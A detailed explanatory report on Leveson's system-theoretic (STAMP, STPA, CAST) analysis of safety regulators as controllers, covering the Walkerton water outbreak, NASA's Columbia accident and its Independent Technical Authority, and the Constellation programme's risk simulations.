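# Regulators as safety controllers: system-theoretic studies of spaceflight, drug, financial and offshore oil oversight, and what they suggest for AI

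## How a regulator can be analysed as a controller, 1997 to 2004

Safety regulators are public bodies that keep dangerous activities within limits, for example by licensing aircraft, approving drugs, inspecting oil rigs and supervising banks. Since the early 2000s, a group of engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has studied them using control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and chemical plant controls. The group treats an agency as one part of a larger system and examines what it must prevent, what powers it has to do so, and how it learns whether those powers are working. Nancy Leveson, the aerospace engineer who leads the group, developed the approach for spacecraft and aircraft. She and others have since applied it to NASA, the painkiller Vioxx, the fall of the investment bank Bear Stearns and a contaminated town water supply in Canada.

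### From a thermostat to a ministry

A household thermostat is a simple controller. If it is set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when its sensor reads less than that, and off again when the reading has risen back to 20. Engineers call this a control loop. The room is the controlled process, switching the heating on or off is the control action, and the temperature reading is the feedback.

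Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published in April 2004, took four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to change the process, a way to find out what state the process is in, and a model of the process. A thermostat's model may hold only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many. The controller acts on its model, which can be wrong even when nothing has broken. For example, a thermostat hung above a radiator will switch the heating off while the rest of the room is still cold.

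An environment ministry that oversees drinking water can be analysed in the same way as the thermostat. Its goal is a safety constraint, which is a limit that the system must not cross. In this case, tap water must never carry contaminants at levels that harm health. The ministry's control actions include approving wells, setting chlorine standards, certifying operators, inspecting utilities and ordering repairs. Its feedback consists of laboratory results, inspection reports and the utilities' own records. Its process model is what its officials believe about the water and the people who run the pumps.

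The ministry, however, controls the water supply only indirectly, through a utility whose managers control the operators, who control the wells and chlorinators. Above the ministry, a legislature passes laws and sets budgets. Leveson calls the whole hierarchy a safety control structure. Commands go down it and information comes up, and each level depends on the information that reaches it. She cites a principle of system theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A safety standard can also take years to write, and may lag behind the technology by the time it takes effect.

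### What STAMP changed, and what it owes to Rasmussen

Most accident investigators had worked with chains of events. They started from the loss, traced it back through broken parts and human errors, and recommended a barrier that would have cut the chain. One of Leveson's two main complaints about this method is that the investigator decides where the chain begins and what links it. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the navigation computer where they needed "ROZO", and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for that step, from a skipped cross-check between the pilots to the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explanation fully accounts for the step, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilots.

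She also objects that some accidents involve no failure at all. At a chemical plant in England, programmers were told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. A low gearbox oil signal arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It held the water at a trickle, as specified, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

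Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the constraint instead of the event. In this model, an accident happens because the control structure did not enforce a constraint. In the reactor's case, the constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does. Broken parts still count as causes, but the analyst must also ask why the control structure did not prevent the breakage from causing harm.

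Much of this came from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In 1997 he argued that organisations under pressure to cut costs migrate toward the edge of safe behaviour without anyone deciding that they should. People make small adjustments that are sensible from their position, and accidents result from "the normal efforts of many actors in their respective daily work context". If the slip that set off an accident had not happened, another would probably have set it off later. Leveson's example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, where managers had shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce before a worker left out a safety disk while washing a pipe.

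Rasmussen also described safety as a hierarchy of control running from government through regulators and companies to staff. In the version he drew with Inge Svedung, each level still contained chains of events, and the emphasis was on what happens after a hazard is released. Leveson extended the control loops down to the hardware, added a hierarchy for system development alongside the one for operations, and classified the ways control can fail. A regulator is supposed to limit drift in the firms it oversees, but its own budget, staff and habits can drift too.

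### Walkerton

The group's early regulatory case was Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800 people. In May 2000, heavy rain carried bacteria from farm manure into one of the town's wells. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002), by the judge who led the official investigation, counted seven dead and more than 2,300 ill. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), a report by Leveson's group for NASA, put the number of ill at 2,400.

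Tracing the outbreak as a chain of events leads quickly to two brothers, Stan and Frank Koebel, who ran the town's water system. For more than 20 years its staff had skipped the chlorine check on most days and logged invented readings. O'Connor found that daily checks during the critical days would very likely have made the outbreak much smaller. At the inquiry, the provincial government argued that Stan Koebel, or the utility, was solely responsible. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) draws heavily on the inquiry's evidence to trace the failure up through the ministries to the provincial cabinet.

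Until 1996 government laboratories tested Walkerton's water. Under provincial guidelines, a laboratory that found unsafe water was to tell the Ministry of the Environment, which was to tell the local Medical Officer of Health, who could order residents to boil their water. That year the province, which was cutting budgets, ended its laboratories' routine testing for towns. *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, a chapter of the Walkerton Inquiry's report, records that the Environment Ministry closed three regional laboratories in July and that 13 Health Ministry laboratories stopped municipal testing in September. Most towns turned to private laboratories, which the government neither licensed nor inspected. The reporting guideline did not bind these laboratories, and some that knew of it still sent results only to their clients, citing confidentiality. In 1997 the Minister of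 Health asked the Minister of the Environment for legislation on reporting, but the Environment Minister declined, saying the guideline covered the matter.

On 17 May 2000 A&L Canada Laboratories, which Walkerton had hired at the end of April, found *E. coli* in the town's samples and told only Stan Koebel. When the local health unit telephoned two days later, Koebel said the water was "okay". The health unit issued its warning on 21 May. O'Connor concluded that a legal duty to report would have brought the warning forward to 19 May at the latest and prevented hundreds of illnesses. A reporting duty would not have kept the bacteria out, but O'Connor judged that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors on the well would have, and the ministry had never made the town install them.

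The Environment Ministry was still receiving some feedback about Walkerton's water but made poor use of it. Between January and April 2000 the private laboratory that Walkerton then used repeatedly found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting in, and according to Leveson it notified the ministry five times. Ministry staff telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the Medical Officer of Health. Dulac and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they write that the loss of feedback made effective oversight "impossible".

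Two years earlier an Environment Ministry inspection had found *E. coli* increasingly often in treated water, and too little chlorine. The ministry listed improvements but never came back to check. The local public health inspector read the report and filed it, assuming the Environment Ministry would deal with the problems. Dulac and colleagues say that each ministry thought the other had followed up, but Leveson's longer account supports this only for the health side. It describes an Environment Ministry that was short of inspectors and had no procedure for following up, which is neglect rather than a mistaken belief that someone else had acted. The town's mayor assumed the utility would act, and the utility's commissioners took Stan Koebel's word that he would. Leveson classes all this as a coordination flaw, typical where several controllers share responsibility for one process.

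### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson's 2004 report sorts unsafe control actions into four types. Later versions of the method state explicitly that an action can come too early as well as too late, and last too long as well as stop too soon. Her Walkerton analysis classifies failures by the part of the control loop that broke rather than by these types, but Ontario's record fits the four types fairly well.

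- A needed action is not given. When the ministry approved the shallow Well 5 in 1979, officials recognised that surface water could contaminate it, yet they attached no operating conditions. Ontario began requiring continuous monitors on such wells in 1994, and no one went back to check the existing ones.
- An unsafe action is given. In 1993 certification became compulsory for water operators. The province certified the Koebels on the strength of their experience, with no course and no examination.
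- The right action comes too early or too late. The province made laboratories report bad results in August 2000, four years after it had withdrawn its own and three months after the deaths.
- An action stops too soon or goes on too long. The 1998 inspection stopped too soon, since the ministry never returned to see whether anyone had made the repairs. An exemption for manure spreading went on too long. The province kept it in place while farms of 50 or 60 animals gave way to factory farms that might hold 1,200 hogs.

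With the four-part list, an analyst has to consider actions that nobody took, which do not appear in a chain of events. The list also separates unsafe actions from blameworthy ones. For example, the boil-water warning of 21 May came too late, but O'Connor found that the health unit had acted diligently on what it knew.

### The procedures

Three procedures put the model to work. CAST, Causal Analysis based on STAMP, is for accidents that have already happened. As Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, sets it out, the analyst proceeds roughly as follows:

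1. Lay out the events just before the loss.
2. Define the system and the hazard.
3. Draw the safety control structure.
4. Examine what happened in the physical process.
5. Work up through the higher levels of control, asking why each controller acted as it did.
6. Examine coordination and communication between controllers.
7. Trace how the structure changed over time and moved toward higher risk.
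8. Write recommendations.

STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for hazards before an accident. The 2004 version has five steps:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. Turn them into safety requirements and constraints.
3. Draw the control structure.
4. Go through each controller's actions and ask how each could be unsafe in any of the four ways.
5. Work out what could bring that about, such as a wrong process model or missing feedback, and change the design to prevent it.

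The 2011 book condenses the core of STPA into two steps, finding the hazardous control actions and then finding their causes.

Leveson tried STPA on Ontario's water system by designing a safety structure from scratch. One choice was where a laboratory should send its results. If it sends them to the utility, which then reports to the ministry, utility staff can withhold or falsify them. If it sends them to both at once, the utility can no longer give the ministry a false process model in this way. Leveson already knew how the Walkerton accident had unfolded, so the design is better evidence of how STPA's reasoning works than of whether it can foresee accidents.

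In a gap analysis, the analyst lists every safety requirement and traces each one to the bodies responsible for carrying it out and enforcing it. Some requirements have no responsible body. Others have several, which may work against one another or leave the work to each other. For Ontario in 1998, the analysis would have listed a ministry, a health unit, a town council and a board of commissioners as responsible for confirming that the utility had corrected the faults found on inspection, but no procedure telling any of them to check.

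### How control decays: system dynamics

A diagram of a control structure is a snapshot. To model drift, Leveson's group added system dynamics, a simulation method that Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. Its models consist of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them. Dulac and colleagues give a small example in which news spreads among 100 people and at first only one of them knows it. If *K* is the number who know, the news spreads at the rate

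d*K*/d*t* = *K*(100 − *K*)/100.

With one person informed, the rate is about one new person per unit of time. It peaks at 25 when half the people know, then falls toward zero as the uninformed run out. Two feedback loops produce this curve. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and here it speeds the spread because each newly informed person can pass the news on. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as the thermostat does, and here it slows the spread because each telling leaves fewer people to tell.

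Leveson's model of Ontario's water system contains a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, the government cuts monitoring, so ministers hear less about bad water. They come to believe that the controls are in better shape than they are, dismiss warnings, and cut what now looks like needless red tape, including more monitoring. The balancing loop should limit this, because less oversight leads to more accidents, which weaken public support for deregulation. Oversight then recovers and the accident rate falls.

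The delay between a cut in oversight and the accidents that follow can defeat the balancing loop. The quiet period after a cut looks like proof that it was harmless, and pressure grows for the next one. Ontario had an early warning in 1996, when a parasite in the drinking water of Collingwood, not far from Walkerton, made hundreds of people ill. Nobody died, and the following year the province shut down its drinking water monitoring programme.

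## NASA's safety organisation and the loss of Columbia, 2003 to 2004

NASA, the American space agency, both flew the space shuttle and oversaw its safety, whereas Ontario's ministries oversaw water that others supplied. Safety offices inside NASA therefore did the work that an outside regulator does elsewhere.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over the western United States on its way back from orbit, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the physical cause to the launch 16 days earlier, when a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after lift-off and breached the heat protection on the leading edge of the left wing. Debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. NASA was also unaware of some earlier launches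 on which foam had come off the same part of the tank. These brought the known total to seven, according to Spaceflight Now's *Findings*, a compilation of the board's conclusions. The board gave NASA's history, budgets and organisation as much weight as the foam.

### Who paid the safety offices, and whom they answered to

The shuttle programme bought safety work from the safety offices at NASA's field centres, and its budget determined how much it could buy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the experts hired to oversee the programme therefore depended on it for their livelihoods. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, had raised the same problem in 1990, when it found that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to judge. It called for central funding, which NASA never adopted.

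NASA's lines of command for safety were also flawed. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but limited it to policy, advice, coordination and budgets. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters. This official ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, and so had to give an independent opinion on work they had taken part in.

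NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but a task force had reported in 2002 that no truly independent safety body had the authority to stop a critical part of a mission. The headquarters safety office had an apparent veto because it signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch. But the safety organisation depended on the programme for money and could not do detailed analyses of its own, so its staff could only approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always knew more. The task force wanted an independent safety body to hold one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The board considered this imperfect, but agreed that such a body should be able to stop flight preparations and intervene after launch.

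Columbia's last flight showed the effects of the safety organisation's lack of independence. Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for images of the orbiter, and programme managers refused. The engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have settled the question. The safety staff in the meetings were largely silent. In Leveson's terms, the safety offices had a control action they could hardly use, and most of their feedback came from the programme they were meant to control.

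*What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, describes how the shuttle programme gradually took over a safety review panel that NASA had set up in 1981. At first the panel's members and chair came from the safety offices. The programme asked to send advisers, who after a few years became members and then began to lead. By 2000 the panel belonged to the programme office, whose people outnumbered the safety engineers and held the chair, in breach of a NASA-wide rule. The panel could now review only "out-of-family" events, meaning those outside normal experience. Foam loss was by then "in-family", so the panel did not examine it. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld base this account partly on their own dealings with NASA and its safety engineers. The takeover closely resembles the drift that Rasmussen described.

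### The call for an independent technical authority

The shuttle had 4,222 components or hazards in its most serious category, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, which allowed the shuttle to fly even though these items did not meet requirements. It had left more than 36 per cent of these waivers unreviewed for ten years. The shuttle programme was responsible for the schedule, cost, technical requirements and waivers, so the managers under pressure to launch could also waive the requirements.

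The board recommended transferring control of requirements and waivers from the programme to an independent technical authority. This authority would write the technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, own the hazard reporting systems and independently verify launch readiness. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have direct command of the shuttle's safety staff and its own resources.

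The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA had entered a foam strike in its main problem database only if someone declared it an in-flight anomaly, so whoever classified events also controlled the feedback. As a result, the database did not show the full extent of the trend.

The board modelled the authority on organisations that keep the owners of technical requirements apart from programme managers, including the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches. The Navy programme had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force launches had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These figures suggest that independence helps, but the organisations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission, and Air Force and commercial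 launches may have differed in more than independent checking.

NASA's Diaz Team reviewed the board's findings and accepted that the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". NASA then set up a technical authority, and the MIT group simulated how it might fail.

### The three loops behind the accident

NASA had already reorganised safety once, after Challenger, and the same faults had returned. Soon after the Columbia accident, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues drew a feedback diagram to explain how. The diagram, in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005), centres on safety, complacency and success in meeting launch targets.

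In the reinforcing loop called "Pushing the Limit", outside pressure to fly becomes pressure inside the programme, so managers launch more often. When they meet their targets, expectations rise, which adds to the pressure. Before the loss of Columbia, much of the pressure came from the International Space Station. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, NASA had promised to complete the station's core by February 2004 and issued screensavers that counted down to the date. Meanwhile, the shuttle budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade.

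A balancing loop called "Limits to Success" eventually stops this growth. Launch pressure and budget cuts lower the priority of safety work, so the programme does less of it. Accidents become more likely, and when one happens, it ends the success that was raising expectations.

In the balancing loop called "Problems have been fixed", safety work fixes problems, so people see less risk and grow complacent, and the programme puts less effort into safety. This gradually undoes what the safety work achieved, and risk becomes high without anyone recognising it.

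As in Ontario, the danger lies in the delay between a cut in safety work and its consequences. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) put this delay at years in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. A run of safe flights proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut raises the chance of losing a shuttle from 1 in 200 flights to 1 in 50. The chance that the next ten flights all end safely would fall from about 95 per cent to 82 per cent, so managers would probably see ten successes either way.

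When Dulac and colleagues ran the simplified diagram as a simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles, increasing gradually while the programme looked safe. They concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems highly successful. This result partly reflects the modellers' starting assumption that success breeds complacency, but evidence from before the accident supports that assumption. In 1999 an independent team that NASA had appointed after several close calls found the programme using past success to justify accepting more risk.

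Leveson and colleagues suggested basing safety work on standards that someone outside the programme enforces, so that schedule and budget pressure could not weaken it. But each NASA programme had chosen which safety standards to apply and could alter them.

### When contracting out becomes dangerous

The group considered the three-loop diagram too simple to reveal much more, so it built a larger model of nine linked parts, including launch rate, the ageing of the shuttle, safety staffing and incident handling. In its simulations, concern for safety exceeded concern for performance only briefly after an accident. Attention to underlying causes lasted roughly until the shuttle flew again, and the long-term rise in risk barely paused.

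One scenario varied how much work NASA gave to contractors, from low to very high. Risk hardly changed until contracting reached a tipping point, beyond which NASA could no longer do the integration and safety oversight that remained its job, and risk climbed substantially. The model tracks the number and experience of safety staff at NASA and its contractors, and compares NASA's experience with the amount needed to oversee the contractors. This suggests that the tipping point comes when NASA no longer has enough experienced people to check the contractors' work, so further contracting leaves more of it unchecked.

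The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives a broadly similar account. In 1996 NASA began moving shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and replaced much of its own inspection with reviews and metrics, an approach it called "insight" instead of "oversight". That November an advisory panel found no unacceptable new risk. In 1999 an independent team reported that the desire to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The match is loose, because the panel reported when the contract was only starting. The scenario also has no numerical threshold for managers to watch for, since its simulated levels run only from "low" to "very high".

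### Marais's archetypes

A full simulation takes a long time to build. When Leveson's group modelled Walkerton, it spent much of its effort working out which variables mattered. Karen Marais, then one of Leveson's doctoral students, looked for patterns that could serve as a starting point. These patterns, called archetypes, are small arrangements of feedback loops that recur in accidents across industries, even where the technology differs. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, presented a preliminary set, which Marais extended in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005).

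In one archetype, a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents. Workers then report less, and managers believe the site has become safer and miss real problems. The remedy is to reward reporting. Marais and Leveson cite related research showing that reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration protected the pilots who made them from prosecution, and fell to about a sixth when it withdrew the protection.

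The complacency archetype applies directly to regulators and generalises the loops in Leveson's Ontario model, in which a period without accidents encourages cuts in oversight. Marais and Leveson advise monitoring risk continuously and setting the level of oversight to match, because the accident rate changes too late to be a useful guide.

Marais built several archetypes of her own for NASA, among them "Contracting the Culture Away". In the 1960s NASA's engineers double-checked all their contractors' work. After the moon landings NASA cut its technical staff heavily, and the remaining engineers spent more time managing contracts and less time testing hardware. As NASA's skill declined, it had to rely on contractors more, which reduced its skill further. In a second reinforcing loop, the space industry gained expertise from NASA's contracts, and by the 1980s it had enough political influence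 to keep NASA from taking the work back.

The archetype explains why an agency might drift toward the tipping point without choosing to. The contractor scenario leaves this out, because its modellers set the level of contracting by hand. Marais wrongly dates the handover to United Space Alliance to 1984. The board dates the contract to 1996, so the handover may help to explain Columbia but cannot have contributed to Challenger.

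### What the models were built from

Leveson and colleagues interviewed current and former employees of NASA's human spaceflight programme. They combined the interviews with histories of the agency, accident and mishap reports, and the better-researched press articles. Leveson also drew on her long association with NASA, including service on its safety advisory panel. Marais worked from one history of NASA and the two shuttle accident reports. She says her archetypes are not a complete explanation.

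The group had also meant to analyse the control structure, which is the core of STAMP. It found the structure "too much of a mess" to be useful and put most of its effort into the simulations. It checked the models by asking experts to review them and by running simulations to see whether the results looked reasonable. It did not calculate the likelihood of an accident.

Some results follow directly from the assumptions. In one scenario, fixing both the symptoms and the underlying causes of an accident left risk higher than fixing the underlying causes alone. The modellers had assumed a fixed budget, so doing both meant that neither was done fully. With a larger budget, the ranking could change.

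The agreement between the models and the board is also weaker evidence than it seems. The board relied mainly on sociologists' theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology and did not use STAMP, but it consulted Leveson, and her group then used its report to build the models. Most of the reports the group listed were about missions that had failed or gone wrong. The Navy's reactor programme also had budget limits and a long record of success, but the group did not apply the same loops to it to see why complacency had not led to an accident there.

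## Testing NASA's new technical authority before it could fail, 2005 to 2026

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted experts outside the shuttle programme to own the programme's technical requirements and decide on waivers. NASA's first attempt at this was the Independent Technical Authority. In 2005 the agency's Chief Engineer asked Leveson's group how it might fail, and the group analysed it that summer, before the authority had a track record.

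The group had already simulated the idea once. Dulac and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had represented the authority by assuming better incident reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff. Risk in the model fell significantly, but those assumptions practically guaranteed that it would. In the new study, the group looked for anything that might keep those improvements from happening or lasting.

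### Warrant holders and trusted agents

NASA's administrator delegated technical authority to the Chief Engineer, who shared it out by issuing warrants. Each warrant let a named expert set the technical requirements in one area and approve or refuse any departure from them. Some warrants covered a system, and the shuttle had three of these, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations. Others covered an engineering discipline across the agency.

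A warrant holder could not report to a programme or project manager, and headquarters paid for the warrant holder's work from a common fund. The warrant holder had as much authority as the programme manager on questions of human safety, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters. Programme managers kept control of budgets and schedules. The existing safety offices stayed in place to check separately that programmes met the requirements.

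No single expert could follow all the work on a spacecraft, so warrant holders relied on trusted agents, engineers around the agency who collected and analysed information for them. Trusted agents charged this work to the headquarters fund, but they also had their usual jobs on projects. The warrant holders' main control action was to approve or refuse, and much of their feedback came through the trusted agents.

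### From one hazard to 250 risks

The analysis had seven steps, which Dulac and colleagues set out in their 2007 report for NASA. The group began by naming the hazard that the authority existed to control, "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident". From this it derived four broad requirements:

- Safety must come first in technical decisions.
- Highly qualified experts must make those decisions, and the whole workforce must be able to contribute.
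- Engineers must have good safety analyses from the start of a design and use them throughout the system's life.
- People with technical objections must have a way to raise them and get them resolved.

The group then broke these down into more detailed requirements. One required NASA to assess every in-flight anomaly for its potential to contribute to a hazard. This still depends on someone classing an event as an anomaly, and many foam strikes had been left out of NASA's problem database because they weren't classed that way.

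In the second step, the group drew NASA's safety control structure with the authority added and listed each body's duties, powers and information needs. In the third step, a gap analysis, it found requirements that the design had left out and others that several bodies shared, and it recommended changes.

The fourth step applied STPA to the organisation. The group identified four general ways in which the authority could go wrong:

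- It makes or approves unsafe decisions.
- It blocks safe ones.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides well, but its decisions have too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and flies its spacecraft.

The group included blocking safe decisions, even though nobody is hurt when a safe launch waits, because an authority that is too cautious or too slow gets in the way of NASA's other goals. It also loses support within the agency, which it needs to enforce anything.

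The group then applied the four types to each body's responsibilities. For example, one of the Chief Engineer's duties was to maintain technical standards. The Chief Engineer might never write a standard, or might write an inadequate one. Outside pressure might weaken a good standard over time, or nobody might update it as conditions changed. The group identified about 250 risks across the whole structure, and most looked important. In the fifth step, it sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that NASA's ordinary procedures could handle.

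A list of 250 risks is too long to monitor, and it does not show which risks would lead to others. In its sixth step, the group ran simulations to find out which risks mattered most and which could give early warning. In the seventh, it made recommendations.

### Lasting success or collapse

The group adapted its nine-part model of the shuttle programme so that one part represented the technical authority. It based this part on NASA's implementation plan and its own experience of the agency. The group tested each part separately before connecting them. For example, it checked whether the part that allocated safety resources kept them constant when there was no schedule or budget pressure.

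It then ran the model 200 times in a Monte Carlo analysis. For each run, the computer picked random values for the inputs that described the authority, such as its resources, staffing and training. Every value was within 30 per cent of a baseline the group had chosen.

The authority succeeded in more than 75 per cent of the runs. In those runs, its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly to their maximum, then declined slowly as safety came to look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. The decline levelled off, and risk stayed very low for most of the simulated period.

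In the other runs, the authority also rose quickly but then collapsed. It lacked some combination of resources, staff, support and power over operational decisions. Frequent accidents made safety urgent again, so NASA put more money into safety analyses, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to make much difference. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

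The 75 per cent figure is the share of runs that went well under the group's baseline and its 30 per cent range, not a forecast, and other choices could give a different share. The runs also covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, while NASA was planning to retire the shuttle in 2010. The 2005 paper attributes the accident that interrupts the successful runs near the end to ageing equipment, but according to the 2007 report the group inserted it. The more useful result is that moderate differences in how NASA set up the authority could lead to very different outcomes, and that successful and unsuccessful runs both looked good at first.

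### When overload feeds itself

The collapse happened because a balancing loop turned into a reinforcing one. When incidents increased, the authority's staff at first investigated more of them, which kept the number of open cases under control. As the load grew, their investigations became less thorough and the resulting fixes worked less well. Eventually the staff could not attend to every case in time, and the growing backlog reduced their capacity further.

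Suppose that 11 new problems arrive each month. Staff can close 12 a month when they hurry, so a small backlog shrinks. Then a burst of incidents overloads them, and they close only eight a month. The backlog now grows by three a month, even after arrivals return to 11. Poor fixes would make it grow faster, because the same problems would come back.

This happens at the tipping point, after which additional incidents lead to less investigation instead of more. Adding resources then may be too late because the authority has already lost its influence. The group concluded that NASA should spread technical decisions among more people instead of passing them all through a few warrant holders.

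### Signs that come too late

The group also used the simulation to look for measures that would warn NASA before the tipping point. The number of outstanding waivers, of which the Columbia board had found thousands, was a lagging indicator in the model. Waivers piled up only once risk was already climbing quickly, because staff resorted to them when they were overwhelmed.

Counting waivers had a second problem, which the simulation did not show. NASA had appointed a task group to check whether it had carried out the board's recommendations before the shuttle flew again. Seven of the group's members published their own criticisms in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They reported that the shuttle programme had often been criticised for its many waivers, so it had become reluctant to add more and recorded unmet requirements in other ways.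 In February 2005 the external tank project put its open certification problems into a separate document, stating that this would make waivers unnecessary. A low count could therefore mean that engineers were meeting the requirements or that they had filed the exceptions elsewhere.

The number of incidents under investigation looked more promising because it rose at the same time as risk. It was therefore not strictly a leading indicator, but it would still have given NASA an earlier warning than waivers. Dulac and colleagues noted that warrant holders might not hear about every problem, and suggested checking the count against NASA's problem database. They expected NASA to need several measures together.

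The best early sign in the model was the health of the authority itself. NASA could not measure this directly, so the group proposed using the quality of the authority's recruits as a substitute. Employees know which jobs carry prestige, so an authority that is losing influence should have trouble attracting the best engineers before accidents increase. NASA could monitor applications, turnover and the standing of its warrant holders and trusted agents.

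The analysis also found a weakness in the authority's independence. Its budget and reporting lines protected warrant holders from the programme's pressures, but trusted agents still worked on projects. A trusted agent might have to report a problem that would delay the project paying for the rest of their time. Heavy workloads in either role could also make them less alert to safety problems. The authority's performance depended heavily on safety analyses by NASA and contractor staff who worked outside it, so its independent decision makers got much of their information from people who were not independent.

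### The Constellation study

In 2006 another part of NASA, the Exploration Systems Mission Directorate, asked the group to apply its method to Constellation, the programme to build successors to the shuttle. Constellation was still being designed, so the group had to model delays, design work and rework instead of launches. NASA had not developed a launch system for astronauts since the 1970s and had little recent data, so the group relied mainly on interviews with 44 people, held in 41 sessions at NASA headquarters and three field centres. Dulac reports over 45 interviews across the two NASA studies in his 2007 doctoral thesis, *A framework for dynamic safety and risk management modeling*, so the technical authority study probably had only a few of its own.

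The interviewers asked who should hold each of 16 safety responsibilities, including deciding what counts as an anomaly. The 29 people who answered disagreed to some extent about every one. The group lacked the time and money to finish the control structure and derive a full list of risks from it, as it had done for the technical authority. It took the risks from the interviews instead, a method it considered less complete.

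Schedule pressure was among the interviewees' most common concerns. Dulac, Owens and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, explain how they represented it. At any point in the simulation, the pressure from managers was

pressure = *K* × (planned progress − actual progress),

where *K* measures how strictly managers enforce the schedule. If a project has completed 40 per cent of its work when it should have completed 45, the gap is 0.05, and a *K* of 10 gives a pressure of 0.5. With a *K* of zero, managers ignore the delay. The group varied *K* from 0 to 10 and varied the pressure to finish safety analyses on time in the same way.

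Very strict enforcement changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent and had little effect on cost, but it made the finished system much less safe. Pressure made people work faster, but it also tired them, so they made mistakes that they later had to correct. Managers under pressure also gave safety analysis a lower priority. Analyses that came after the design was settled could not influence it, so its flaws remained.

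Giving safety a high priority made the system safer and usually cheaper, because engineers had less work to redo. But some of the cheapest runs combined strict schedules with a low priority for safety. Those projects cost less because they finished earlier with an unsafe system, so low cost alone did not show that a system was safe.

The finding about schedules partly reflects the group's assumptions, including links between delay, exhaustion and rework taken from earlier research on project management. The shuttle's return to flight offers some independent support. Crippen and colleagues found that NASA repeatedly set launch dates a few months ahead and then postponed them, and that engineers chose quick solutions they would have rejected had they known the shuttle would stay grounded for two years. On one fuel tank, NASA fitted a simple lip to stop ice forming on a joint, despite evidence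 that the joint might need a heater. It later had to roll the shuttle back from the launch pad to install a heater.

The group ran five other scenarios:

- Constellation was due to take over the shuttle programme's budget and workforce. Unless it hired faster, it would also inherit the shuttle's low ratio of NASA staff to contractors. A higher ratio made the finished system safer.
- Large reserves of time in the schedule shortened development and improved safety.
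- Giving safety staff more influence improved safety greatly at a slight cost in money and time.
- Putting respected technical leaders in safety jobs also improved it greatly and cost almost nothing.
- Small, frequent changes to the requirements did almost as much damage as large, infrequent ones.

These results compare policies within one model and do not show how much any of them would have changed Constellation, which ended in 2010 without carrying a crew.

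### Why NASA replaced the authority

By the time the group published its Constellation report, NASA had begun to dismantle the arrangement the group had analysed in 2005. Michael Griffin became administrator in April 2005, and after the shuttle's first return flight that summer, he and the Chief Engineer moved technical authority into the existing engineering organisations at the field centres. The old and new systems overlapped during 2006, and NASA wrote the new one into its programme management rules in 2007.

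NASA wanted the organisation responsible for a technical discipline, rather than a single warrant holder, to own that discipline's requirements. It also thought a separate network of experts blurred responsibility and that the agency needed more technical skill throughout its workforce. New technical fellows took over some of the discipline warrant holders' work, such as maintaining standards and advising on difficult problems, but had no technical authority.

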